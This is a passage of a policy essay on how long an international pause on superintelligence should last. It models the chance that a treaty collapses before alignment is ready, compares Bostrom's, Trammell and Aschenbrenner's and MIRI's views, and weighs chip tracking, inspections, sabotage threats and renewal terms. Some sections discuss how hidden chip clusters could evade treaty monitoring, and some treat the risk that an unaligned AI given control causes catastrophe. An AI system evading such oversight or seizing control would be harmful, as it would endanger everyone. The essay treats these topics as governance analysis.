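- B(t) is the chance of a good outcome if the agreement collapses at that point instead.
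- h is the hazard rate, the yearly chance of collapse.
- u is the value of one more year under the pause for its own sake. A u of 0.02 means that people would give up two percentage points of V to have the year.

Suppose the parties could hand over control today but are thinking of waiting a short time, dt. With probability h × dt the agreement collapses and they get B. Otherwise V has risen by V′ × dt, where V′ is its yearly rate of increase. Waiting is therefore worth

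u dt + (1 − h dt)(V + V′ dt) + h dt × B,

compared with V for handing over now. Ignoring the tiny terms in dt², waiting pays while

V′ + u > h(V − B).

The left side is the benefit of waiting another year, and the right side is the chance of a collapse multiplied by how much worse a collapse would be than a planned handoff.

Suppose, for example, that V = 0.9 − 0.5e^(−t/5). A handoff on the first day would then have a 40% chance of going well, and that chance would rise quickly at first before levelling off just below 90%. All the numbers are invented except the 6.5% hazard, which Plan A estimates for its deal.

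| Yearly hazard | V − B | Value of a year (u) | Best date | V on that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3 | 0 | 14 years | 87% |
| 6.5% | 0.3 | 0 | 8 years | 80% |
| 15% | 0.3 | 0 | 4 years | 68% |
| 6.5% | 0.1 | 0 | 14 years | 87% |
| 6.5% | 0 | 0 | None | – |
| 6.5% | 0.3 | 0.02 | None | – |

At the same 6.5% hazard, the best date can be year 8, year 14 or never, so decay alone doesn't set a deadline. Anyone arguing for a deadline must also show that a collapse would be clearly worse than a planned handoff, and that by the proposed date another year of delay would add too little to be worth the risk.

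In the last row, the expected yearly loss from collapse is 0.0195, just under the 0.02 that the year is worth. If a year were worth 0.01, the risk of collapse would set a date for handing over control, about 12 years in.

The rule multiplies the hazard by the damage, so halving the damage from a collapse delays the date as much as halving the chance of one, by about three and a half years in the example. An agreement that lets unused chips pile up moves the date earlier, because the overhang makes a collapse worse.

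Missing the best handover date by a few years only slightly lowers the chance of a good outcome. At a 6.5% hazard, the best date is year 8. A plan to hand over then has a 41% chance of collapsing first, and the overall chance of a good outcome, counting those collapses, is 61%. That chance is 59% if the parties aim for year 5 and 58% if they aim for year 15. It falls to 52% if they aim for year 2, six years too early, which is about the same as if they aim for year 30, 22 years too late.

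### If the hazard rises or falls

Under the three risk patterns used earlier for Plan A's deal, the best time to hand over control is about year 12 if the risk of collapse falls as the deal ages, year 8 if it stays constant and year 7 if it rises. This assumes that the extra years have no value in themselves.

The gap widens if people value the extra years even slightly. With u at 0.01, the date is still year 8 under the rising hazard, but there is no date under the falling one. Whenever the hazard falls towards zero and a year under the pause has some value, the agreement eventually becomes safe enough that waiting is always better than handing over control. If the hazard keeps rising and collapse remains worse than a planned handoff, handing over control eventually becomes the better choice.

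The rule can also mislead when the hazard falls over time, because it accounts only for the immediate future. Suppose an agreement has a 15% yearly hazard for its first five years and 2% after that. Under the rule alone, the parties would hand over in year 4, with a 68% chance of a good outcome. Planning to wait until year 14 would raise that chance to 75%, even with the risk of collapse included, because only one more year of waiting would carry the higher hazard.

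A foreseeable rise in the risk of collapse is a reason to hand over control sooner. If everyone expects a government hostile to the agreement to take office next year, the current leaders have more reason to do so this year, provided they have an AI system that is safe to hand control to.

### When the handoff window is empty

Research progress determines when the handoff window opens, and politics largely determines how long people can rely on the agreement, so nothing guarantees that the window will open while the agreement is still reliable.

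Suppose that in the first example leaders refuse to hand over control until V reaches 85%, which takes eleven and a half years. At a 6.5% hazard, the agreement has a 47% chance of lasting that long, so the window is more likely than not to be empty. At 2%, the chance is 79%. If leaders insist on 95%, the window is empty at any hazard, because V levels off below 90%. More time would not help them, and they would need a different approach to alignment.

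Gan examines a similar conflict in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asking whether a regulator can limit both the danger from AI and the delay. In his scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed and the regulator allows 12 months of delay, after which a rival might catch up. Without any safety research, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the regulator's limit permits, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. Even with all of the laboratory's compute, that takes 17.2 of the available 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits, and the regulator has to set them before anyone knows how productive the research is.

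Parties to a treaty would be in a worse position, since they wouldn't know their deadline either.

The rule and the window can also conflict. At a 6.5% hazard, the best date under the rule is year 8, when a handoff has a 20% chance of going badly. Someone who applies the rule accepts that chance of disaster because waiting looks slightly worse. Leaders who require an 85% chance of success would not consider a handoff until more than three years later. Plan A's supporters favor the stricter test, at least in principle. Scott Alexander would hand over control only once people were very certain that the AIs were fully aligned.

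The conflict is sharpest when a collapse seems imminent. If V is 0.4 and B is 0.1, and the agreement will certainly fail next month, the rule favours handing over control at once, despite a 60% chance of disaster. The coming collapse makes waiting worse, but it doesn't make an unsafe AI any less likely to misuse its power.

Even as a choice between two bad options, handing over control would be hard to defend in practice. Leaders would be comparing two guesses made in a crisis, and they could not reverse the handoff if they guessed wrong. After a collapse, people might still negotiate or slow their own programmes. When the window looks likely to be empty, using the remaining time to repair the agreement and limit the damage from a collapse makes more sense. Governments could also restart development in a way they can still stop, which needs a lower standard of proof than a permanent transfer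 of control.

### What delay costs people alive today

So far we have assumed that u is positive or zero, meaning that another year of waiting is either pleasant or neutral. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that waiting does great harm, because about 170,000 people die every day and a successful superintelligence might save most of them. He deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist.

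He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%.

That comparison leaves out the option of waiting for a safer launch, so Bostrom adds it. His model has the same form as the rule above, with life-years in place of chances. The hazard is now a person's own yearly risk of dying, B is zero because the dead gain nothing, and u is one year of life. The best time to launch is

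t = ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)] / r,

where p is the chance of catastrophe today, r is the yearly log rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, people gain by launching at once.

| Chance of catastrophe today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
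| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays make sense only when the danger is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves very quickly, the safety work is soon finished, and if it barely improves, people die during the delay for little benefit. In the table's middle case, people would launch the AI after 9.4 years, with a 19% chance of catastrophe remaining.

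Bostrom then lets the pace of safety research vary. He expects moderate progress before the dangerous system exists, rapid progress for weeks or months once researchers can study it, good progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. On these assumptions, it is often best to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years. The schedule is his guess, but it supports the claim that the safety gained per year eventually shrinks.

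He also shows why aiming for a fixed date may be a mistake. In one version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it each time their work cuts the remaining risk by another 20%. A dangerous system usually fails and a fairly safe one usually passes. The best policy is then to launch early if the tests go well and keep working if they don't. In the first example, waiting another year around year 8 risks about two percentage points. A test that caught half of the bad systems would be worth five percentage points if researchers could then fix half of those it caught.

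Deaths make u negative in the original rule. If 2.5% of people die each year and a handoff has an 80% chance of saving them, a year's delay lowers expected survival by about two percentage points. With u at −0.02 and a 6.5% hazard, the best handoff date in the first example moves from year 8 to before year 5.

Under Plan A, however, the death rate would fall. *Introducing Plan A* imagines a cure for cancer by 2035, and Alexander thinks people will probably have conquered ageing by 2100 if AIs take that long to be sure superintelligence is safe. If better medicine cut the death rate by 90% before launch, Bostrom's formula would put the best launch date in the middle case 32 years away instead of 9.4. Bostrom accepts that cheap protection against ageing could justify waiting decades, though he finds a much smaller effect if people care less about distant years. A halt that froze AI at today's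 level would probably delay such medicine, so the deaths would count more heavily against it.

People also differ in how long they can wait. The old and the ill have the most to gain from an early launch, as Bostrom points out, while healthy young people have time to wait for a safer one.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has angered people who think superintelligence is being rushed. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls it an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. In the forum version of the paper, he writes that he had planned to study the effect on existential risk as well, but put it off and might never do it. That effect is the larger part of the question for anyone who cares about future generations.

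### What delay costs the long-run future

If what matters most is whether humanity survives, the ordinary deaths during a year of delay matter little compared with even a small change in the chance of survival. The main drawback of delay is then that civilisation remains exposed to other catastrophes. According to Bostrom, Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) gives a simple rule for this case: wait until the yearly proportional gain in safety has fallen to the yearly background risk from those catastrophes.

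In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that stopping technological progress is not safe if dangerous technology already exists. They also argue that the rate of progress that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

In their 2024 version, they assume that each level of technology carries some yearly risk of catastrophe, for instance from nuclear or biological weapons. If civilisation stays at one level forever, the risks add up until a catastrophe is practically certain. It can survive only by reaching levels at which the risk falls towards zero, and getting there sooner means spending less time in danger. Growth also makes people richer, and richer people are more willing to give up consumption for safety, so the risk may rise at first and then fall.

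This is a strong argument against never building superintelligence, if superintelligence is what would make the world safe, but a weak argument against waiting ten years. In one illustration, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's risk at 0.1% a year and get a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same numbers, ten years without technological progress would lower it by about 0.6 points. If that delay reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe by even two points, it would improve humanity's overall chance of survival.

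Their main result also concerns speeding up or slowing down all technology together, whereas a halt on AI slows only one part. During a halt, biotechnology could keep producing new dangers while people lacked AI that might have defended against them, or governments could use the time to strengthen defences against those dangers.

Their argument is also strongest for the danger of staying at one level of technology. They find that speed can raise or lower the danger of moving to a new level, which Gan also treats separately. Superintelligence mostly poses this second danger, so their case for speed applies to it less clearly.

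None of these models includes a treaty that might collapse. Adding one to the middle case of Bostrom's table, where the chance of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls 10% a year, shows roughly how much a treaty's decay matters to each view. This estimate assumes that the yearly hazard of collapse is 6.5% and that a collapse halves whatever people could have expected from launching. For the long-run view, it counts only survival and uses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's background risk of 0.1% a year.

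| What counts | Best date without collapse | Risk then | Best date with collapse | Risk then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life for present people | 9.4 years | 19% | 3.4 years | 35% |
| Humanity's survival | 38 years | 1% | 6.9 years | 24% |

A risk of collapse narrows the gap between the two views' dates from almost thirty years to less than four. The risk matters more to people who care about the distant future, because they would otherwise wait much longer. Their date without this risk assumes that safety keeps improving at the same rate for 38 years, which is optimistic.

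The right-hand column shows that such dates are not necessarily safe. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would launch with a 24% chance of catastrophe, because the agreement was too fragile to wait longer. Strengthening the agreement would help much more here than choosing a better date. If the parties could cut the hazard from 6.5% to 2%, the long-run date would move from about 7 years to 16 and the risk at launch would fall to 9%.

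### MIRI's case for a halt of decades

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think building superintelligence with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. As Bostrom reads them, they want a treaty with no end date but also seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

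On this view, V and B are both close to zero until researchers solve alignment. A planned handoff to an unaligned AI ends in the same disaster as a race, so fear of a race is no reason to hand over control sooner. A halt helps only if it lasts until alignment is solved.

Suppose researchers have a constant yearly chance s of solving alignment, and the agreement has a constant yearly chance h of collapsing. The chance that they solve alignment before the agreement collapses is s/(s + h). If a solution takes 30 years on average, this chance is 34% when h is 6.5% and 63% when h is 2%. A more durable agreement improves these odds, but no choice of handover date does.

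Faster research would also raise the chance of success, but MIRI and Plan A's supporters disagree about using AI to speed it up. If expert-level AIs cut the average time to a solution to ten years, the chance of success at a 6.5% hazard would rise from 34% to 61%. MIRI objects that developing those AIs is itself dangerous and brings the world closer to superintelligence if the agreement fails. Both sides accept some risk to get a solution in time, but Plan A's supporters accept more risk from the AI, while MIRI relies more on the treaty.

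MIRI wants a treaty that lasts for decades, but a treaty may not last that long. If even a well-run halt would collapse within about ten years, as *AI 2040* finds plausible, and human researchers need thirty, a halt would probably fail too. That wouldn't make an early handoff any better.

Handing over too early would be a worse mistake than waiting too long. Suppose the agreement has reached year 8 and nobody knows whether the first example or MIRI is right. If the first example is right, handing over now has an 80% chance of going well, and planning to wait until year 30 lowers that to about 65%. If MIRI is right and alignment remains unsolved, waiting still has about a one-in-three chance of going well, while handing over has perhaps a 5% chance. MIRI's view could therefore give leaders a good reason to keep waiting even if they weren't convinced it was right.

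Plan A would let the parties extend the pause rather than hand over control to an unaligned AI. But a published date could put pressure on the people who judge whether alignment is good enough. If they have promised 2040 and the treaty looks shaky in 2039, they may be tempted to lower their standards.

### Whether an announced date brings the collapse forward

The rule leaves out the effect that the parties' own plans may have on the risk of collapse. If both governments know that restraint ends in a certain year, each may want to enter that year in a strong position. One might recruit researchers, prepare training runs or move chips to where it could use them quickly. The other would see some of this and start preparing too, and either could decide to act first.

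Suppose that in the first example such preparations raise the hazard to 20% in each of the last two years before a handoff in year 8. The chance of a good outcome falls from 61% to 57%. The parties could do better by moving the handoff to year 6, before the dangerous period begins. But if both expected that, they would start preparing in year 4, and the same reasoning would favor an even earlier handoff.

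The strength of this effect would depend on what comes after the date. If an ordinary race followed, any head start would be valuable. If both countries handed control to AIs they trusted, a last-minute lead would be worth less, since those AIs are meant to stop either country from attacking the other. It might still have some value, though. *Introducing Plan A* expects countries or companies to give AIs their own values, and the AIs to settle conflicts by bargaining. Each government would want its side to bargain from a stronger position.

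But a known end date can also make late cheating pointless, as Gan's model of two rivals showed. Although past treaties are only loosely comparable, a known expiry date did not always cause an early rush to build weapons. Japan waited until the naval treaties had ended before it began building its giant battleships, and Russia offered to keep to New START's limits even after the treaty expired.

Replacing the date with a condition, such as an agreed standard of proof for alignment, would make the timing harder to anticipate. It wouldn't remove the problem, because both governments would notice when researchers were close to meeting the condition.

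A scheduled review may have an advantage over a vague promise because it would force decision-makers to choose. Bostrom warns that people who intend to launch superintelligence one day may find every particular day too soon, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. At any given time, the decision-makers may also expect to live for several more decades and so prefer to leave the risk for later. The risk of endless delay is a reason to schedule a decision rather than a handover, since they could still decide to wait.

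### Who estimates the decay, and whether a deal can recover

Companies that would profit from a restart have an interest in describing the agreement as doomed, as does a government that thinks it would win the race. In the first example, persuading leaders that the hazard is 6.5% when it is 2% would bring the handoff forward by six years and lower their overall chance of a good outcome by almost three percentage points.

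Predictions of collapse can also help cause it. If American officials keep saying the deal won't last, the Chinese government has reason to prepare for its end, and those preparations make the officials look right.

That does not refute the argument from decay, because people can have an interest in a claim that is true. Others have an interest in understating the risk. The staff of a large inspection agency, for example, might play down signs of trouble because the agency would lose its purpose if the agreement ended. If leaders believed the hazard was 2% when it was really 6.5%, they would wait six years too long and lose about two points. It would be sensible to base the estimate on things outsiders can check, such as refused inspections and unresolved complaints, and to give no role in making it to anyone whose budget or share price depends on the answer.

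The rule also treats a collapse as final, but governments have replaced broken agreements before. B should account for the chance that the parties restore the deal before anyone gains a decisive lead. If they had a one-in-three chance of restoring it on equally good terms, the expected damage from a collapse in the first example would fall from 0.3 to 0.2, and the best date would move from year 8 to year 10. With a two-in-three chance, the best date would be about year 14.

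The chance of renewal probably falls as unused chips accumulate, because the parties would have less time to negotiate. A renewed deal would also count as new, so it might not last long if new agreements are more fragile than older ones.

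## Terms that make an agreement last longer

If the parties fear that their agreement will fail before alignment is ready, they can plan an earlier end or try to make the agreement last longer. The MIRI draft and Plan A both include terms meant to make an agreement last longer. Both would track chips in similar ways, but they differ on whether to publish research, whether to limit chip production and how the delay should end.

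### Lowering the cap and limiting research

As algorithms improve, a compute cap has to fall to give the same protection. The MIRI draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP and monitors training above 10^22. A technical body tests models from the monitored range and can propose new thresholds. If waiting would be dangerous, the body's director can change a cap immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the executive council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto.

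Scher and colleagues also schedule a review conference every three years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the cap must fall 27-fold between conferences, or about fivefold if progress runs at half that rate. Most cuts would then have to go through the faster procedure, where one reluctant government can stop them. Negotiators could instead write yearly cuts into the treaty and require both governments to agree before skipping one. They might choose the wrong rate, though, and every cut would outlaw more harmless work.

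The parties could also try to slow the research that makes cuts necessary. The MIRI draft restricts work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Authorities would prohibit some of this work and monitor the rest. Developers could still build AI for specific uses such as medical diagnosis. Any training run in the monitored band would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site and could use only methods from an approved list.

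Enforcement looks feasible for the largest projects because few people know how to run them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred crucial to the most advanced work. Officials could interview many of them and keep track of where they work. An international centre set a precedent for paying such people when it began funding peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists in 1994. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge. A few of them could explore a new approach to AI on ordinary computers without attracting attention.

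Past attempts to contain knowledge had mixed results. American law has treated nuclear weapons designs as secret since 1946, even when private citizens work them out independently. The courts have never settled whether this violates free speech. Until 1996, the United States also restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon, but a free program called PGP had spread abroad years earlier. AI methods are closer to encryption than to nuclear weapons, because people can copy software and use it without uranium.

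### Publishing research or keeping it secret

Plan A would make companies publish their methods so that independent scientists can look for risks the developers missed. Publication would also give the American and Chinese governments less reason to fear a hidden breakthrough, because their developers could read each other's work. The MIRI draft instead forbids members to publish, teach or fund prohibited research, because spreading those ideas would help anyone who later breaks the halt.

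Publication could help a secret project a great deal. Suppose a government hides some chips for ten years, never adds to them, and relies on published research for better algorithms. If algorithmic progress is 3x a year, its chips will do the work of about 59,000 times as many. If restrictions cut progress to a quarter of that rate on a log scale, the multiple is about 16.

In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander says that modest measures could slow the improvement of chips and algorithms, but that stopping it completely might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions". Scher and colleagues answer a similar objection by arguing that a race is the greater threat to freedom, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a good reply to someone who wants to race, but it is less persuasive against Plan A, which also delays superintelligence and would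 place fewer limits on what people may study.

The two proposals are more similar than they first appear. Under the MIRI draft, researchers doing permitted but sensitive work must show it to the technical body, which must pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments. Each government would therefore see much of what the other's researchers were doing, while the rest of the world would not. This arrangement would keep useful methods from a third country or a private group, but not from the two governments best placed to cheat.

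Publication also lets outsiders notice a danger that both governments have overlooked or chosen to ignore. One compromise would be to publish safety findings and test results, but let only inspectors see methods that make training cheaper. This distinction would be hard to apply consistently, because research that explains how a model works can also help people build a better one.

### Registering chips and limiting production

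The MIRI draft would give owners of more than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, 120 days to place them in declared facilities. Each country would submit a register of these clusters, update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials certified their destruction. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Such tracking looks practical because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes a machine needed to produce them.

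Plan A's procedure is similar. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them into data centres called "whitesites", where each country can send auditors. *Introducing Plan A* claims that each country could be confident that at least 98.5% of the other's chips were in these sites.

That percentage is the AI Futures Project's estimate of the share of existing chips that the governments could find, so it is what the project hopes to achieve. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. Friedman, who gives the plan's target as about 99% of the world's AI compute, is more doubtful. He reports that the project itself rates core work on physical inspection, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track.

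Even if the parties reached 98.5%, the hidden remainder could be dangerous. Scher and colleagues stress that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Since sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, hidden clusters of different sizes would take the following times to reach the MIRI cap, or a system that needs 1,000 times as much compute:

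| Hidden H100s | How hard they are to find, according to Scher and colleagues | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Below this number, possibly quite difficult | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 4 months |

A secret project could break the cap in less than two weeks with a cluster that inspectors might never find. Building a dangerous system would take far longer if it needed 1,000 times as much compute. The agreement's safety depends on that margin, and better algorithms reduce it. If China had the equivalent of a million H100s (an invented number), 1.5% of them would be 15,000 chips, which would need about two years to reach 10^27 FLOP. A real project would also need chips for experiments.

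Registering chips does not stop them from accumulating. The MIRI draft lets the executive council limit yearly production to replacements for old chips and a modest number of new ones. But the council acts only by consensus, so either government could block a limit. This seems a serious gap, because growth in compute leaves less time to respond to a secret breach or to negotiate after a collapse. A treaty meant to last for decades would be safer if the limit applied from the start and the council had to agree to raise it.

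Limiting chip production would deprive people of some benefits of permitted AI. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips and closing the factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but they judged the extra safety wasn't clearly worth the loss. Plan A also needs the chips for alignment work.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating can also reveal military secrets. Without that risk, they say, a country could prove it was complying by letting inspectors go anywhere.

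In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches. Let S be the value that the two create by avoiding an arms race or war, λ the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the watcher notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. An attempt costs k, and success is worth G more to the cheater than being caught and punished. Leaving out a small discount for later payoffs, a deal can deter cheating if

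[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the most a cheater can lose if the deal ends, multiplied by the chance that it ends. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. If the prize is larger or can be reached faster, the watcher needs a higher τ, and so closer inspections. But closer inspections also improve the watcher's prospects in a war. Beyond some point, the watcher would do better to use what it has learned than to keep the deal. If deterring a cheater takes more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, no deal is possible.

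Three case studies support this account. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. It had reason to fear inspections because the office responsible for hiding weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could watch from outside the shipyard, but could not agree on armies or aircraft. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how short of supplies its forces were.

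During the Cold War, American negotiators proposed inspections of missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised they could not accept such inspections themselves. The INF Treaty became possible after they designed a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the details of other missiles made there. This is good evidence that governments worry about exposing secrets, though three cases are too few to establish how often that worry prevents a deal.

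AI agreements may partly avoid this problem. The largest data centres, like battleships, are too big to hide. Companies own most of them, and many contain few military secrets. The parties can also put chips in new buildings that contain nothing else worth spying on, as Plan A proposes. A device that reported only whether a training run had exceeded the cap could do for AI what the sensor did for missiles. IFP, an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre, and wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring compute without the other side's help. Satellites provided such monitoring in the Cold War, and Coe and Vaynman credit them with making possible the first agreement to limit strategic missiles.

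Military AI will be harder to inspect. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that arms control is least likely when inspectors cannot easily tell civilian from military uses of a technology and when it is deeply embedded in both the economy and the armed forces. Civilian and military uses of AI chips are already hard to tell apart, and the chips become more embedded in both sectors each year. The MIRI draft would allow lighter inspections at sensitive sites such as intelligence agencies' data centres. That would make the treaty easier to accept, but a cheating government would also know where to hide its project.

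Coe and Vaynman suggest relying on an outside monitor that reveals only whether a state is complying. The technical body in MIRI's draft would not protect secrets this way, because it must share all its information with Washington and Beijing. The draft also tells challenge inspectors to report only what is relevant, which is in tension with that requirement. Commercial training sites look easier to inspect than most weapons, but military sites and the work of individual researchers do not. This favours reaching an agreement early, before armed forces depend on the chips.

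### Finding and answering a breach

Under the MIRI draft, members can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host country must open the site within 24 hours. The executive council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. The treaty banning chemical weapons avoids this problem by letting a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote against it, but no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years.

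The draft therefore relies heavily on spies and informants. It requires members to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum. This seems wise, since Iraq's hidden biological weapons programme came to light only after Saddam's son-in-law defected, and a defector also exposed much of the Soviet one. But a defector may come forward years too late. Cheaper technical monitoring would also help. In Gan's model, halving its cost extends an agreement from about 19 months to 32.

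A government under suspicion would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain. If sanctions failed, or there was no time for them, any member could sabotage or even bomb its facilities. The other members would promise not to treat a necessary and proportionate attack as aggression. The threat of attack might deter a small country, but it seems unlikely that either the United States or China would trust that promise enough to bomb the other's data centres.

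Plan A relies on each government being able to destroy the other's compute, though Forethought doubts that either would do it. A milder option, which Scher and colleagues mention but leave out of their draft, is to use chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. A threat to withhold renewal is easier to believe than a threat to destroy compute, because it requires no attack and can be reversed. But a determined cheater might remove the licensing locks, and either side could threaten to switch off the other's chips during an unrelated trade dispute.

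*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how states could use sabotage to halt AI projects without a treaty. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect rivals to disable its project before it succeeds. The same threat could also support an agreement, since a government that left would still face it.

But the rivals would need to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that counts of chips and data centres are a poor guide to how close a project is to success. A government relying on them might strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one that had found a better algorithm. The article also points out that the scheme would itself need considerable cooperation, because the rivals would have to communicate, verify each other's conduct and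 build data centres away from civilians.

A successful strike might not delay a rival for long either. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* models the delay by setting a limit on the rival's effective compute, then estimating how strikes would change its supply. As a rough guide, if chips and algorithms together improve tenfold a year, destroying 90% of a country's chips sets it back about one year, and destroying 99% sets it back about two. The delay would be longer if the attack also destroyed chip factories. Otherwise the attacker would have to strike repeatedly, risking war each time.

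Strict enforcement might also end an agreement sooner. NIPP (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, complains that the US government tends to overlook violations to save a treaty, which may prolong the treaty but make the country less safe. For AI, where one successful breach could be decisive, an agreement that ended publicly after a serious violation would protect people better than one that survived because its parties ignored the violation.

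### Benefits and laws that keep members in

Plan A gives people a reason to support restraint by letting them use AI up to the level of top human experts. Other countries that followed the rules would get access to these systems, data centres on their territory and a share of the new wealth. Americans would receive a dividend that grows from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. If the economy grew nearly that fast, few voters would feel the delay had made them poor.

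Such benefits help an agreement last only if a country loses them by leaving. Under Plan A, a government that broke the deal might lose its data centres but would still know how to build the AI that had made it rich. The MIRI draft ties benefits to membership more directly, since only members may own large clusters or buy AI chips freely. The ozone treaty's ban on trade with non-members is fairly good evidence that such a rule can work, although countries may want superintelligence much more than they wanted refrigerator chemicals.

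The parties also have to worry about who benefits more. *Introducing Plan A* gives the example of an American economy that grows 150% a year while China's grows 100%. If the two started equal, America's would be nine times as large after ten years, and America could then overpower China without breaking any rule about AI. Plan A would confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all sides monitor. This would let China see such a gap forming, but the two governments would still have to agree on how to divide the growth.

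The parties could also share the work on alignment. Gan found that matching safety research extends the agreement in his main example by about six months, though his payoffs suggest that safer AI can also make a breakout more tempting. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, written by a reader, criticizes the scenario for saying too little about incentives for safety research, though the plan succeeds only if someone solves alignment. A treaty could require each side to spend a fixed share of its monitored compute on this research.

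Domestic law can protect an agreement from a change of leader. The MIRI draft requires members to punish prohibited research and assign an agency to prevent it. Congress has already written US duties under the treaties on chemical weapons and ozone into law. A president who left an AI treaty would still be bound by a similar law until Congress repealed it, but a hostile administration could stop enforcing it much sooner. Chinese legislation would reassure Americans less because the Communist Party controls the legislature.

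Jane Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or unrest can make arms control possible, according to a summary by New Books Network (2026). The parties to an agreement could use such moments to strengthen their inspections.

### How two governments decide together

Plan A has America and China raise the ceiling on AI capability together, but *Introducing Plan A* doesn't explain what happens if American officials judge a new system safe and Chinese officials disagree. Critics could therefore object that the plan requires many joint decisions without a clear procedure for making them. Friedman similarly argues that verification cannot replace trust, because the parties must still rely on shared rules for classifying systems, standards of evidence and bodies that settle disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures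 Project's scenario, predicts that trying to carry out the scenario would not achieve its authors' goals.

Defenders of Plan A could reply that disagreement is usually safe, because a dispute leaves the old ceiling in place if both governments must consent to a higher one. The scenario also lists bad decisions that could make the plan fail, including regulators deferring to companies, officials approving unsafe systems because they want to believe in their own success, and a leader racing ahead and daring the others to stop him. But the list doesn't explain how two governments should settle a dispute.

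Disagreement becomes dangerous when safety requires a new restriction. If someone discovers a much better algorithm, the old ceiling may be too high, and a government that benefits from the discovery could refuse to lower it. The MIRI draft has clearer procedures but the same problem, because its emergency cuts expire after thirty days unless both governments approve them. Both proposals would be safer if an emergency restriction stayed in force until both governments agreed to lift it. One government might abuse this rule to hold back the other's companies, so the rule would need a limit, such as a small number of uses per year or an independent technical review.

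### Fixed dates, renewals and conditions

Plan A has a target date and the MIRI treaty has none. Some treaties fall between the two because they expire unless the members renew them.

Each renewal gives an agreement another chance to fail. If the parties have a 90% chance of agreeing each time and nothing else goes wrong, a treaty with ten-year terms has an 81% chance of reaching year thirty. With five-year terms the chance is 59%, and with three-year terms 39%. Reviews, which the MIRI draft uses, avoid this problem because the treaty continues unless the parties decide to change it.

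The case for renewals is that governments can bargain over them. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that New START was about to expire in 2021 when President Biden agreed to extend it for five years without conditions. Some experts had wanted a shorter extension, conditional on Russia negotiating in good faith about weapons the treaty didn't cover. That might have produced a broader treaty, but only if Russia believed that the United States would otherwise let the existing one lapse. Threatening to let an agreement on superintelligence lapse would be reckless, because a failed negotiation could restart the race.

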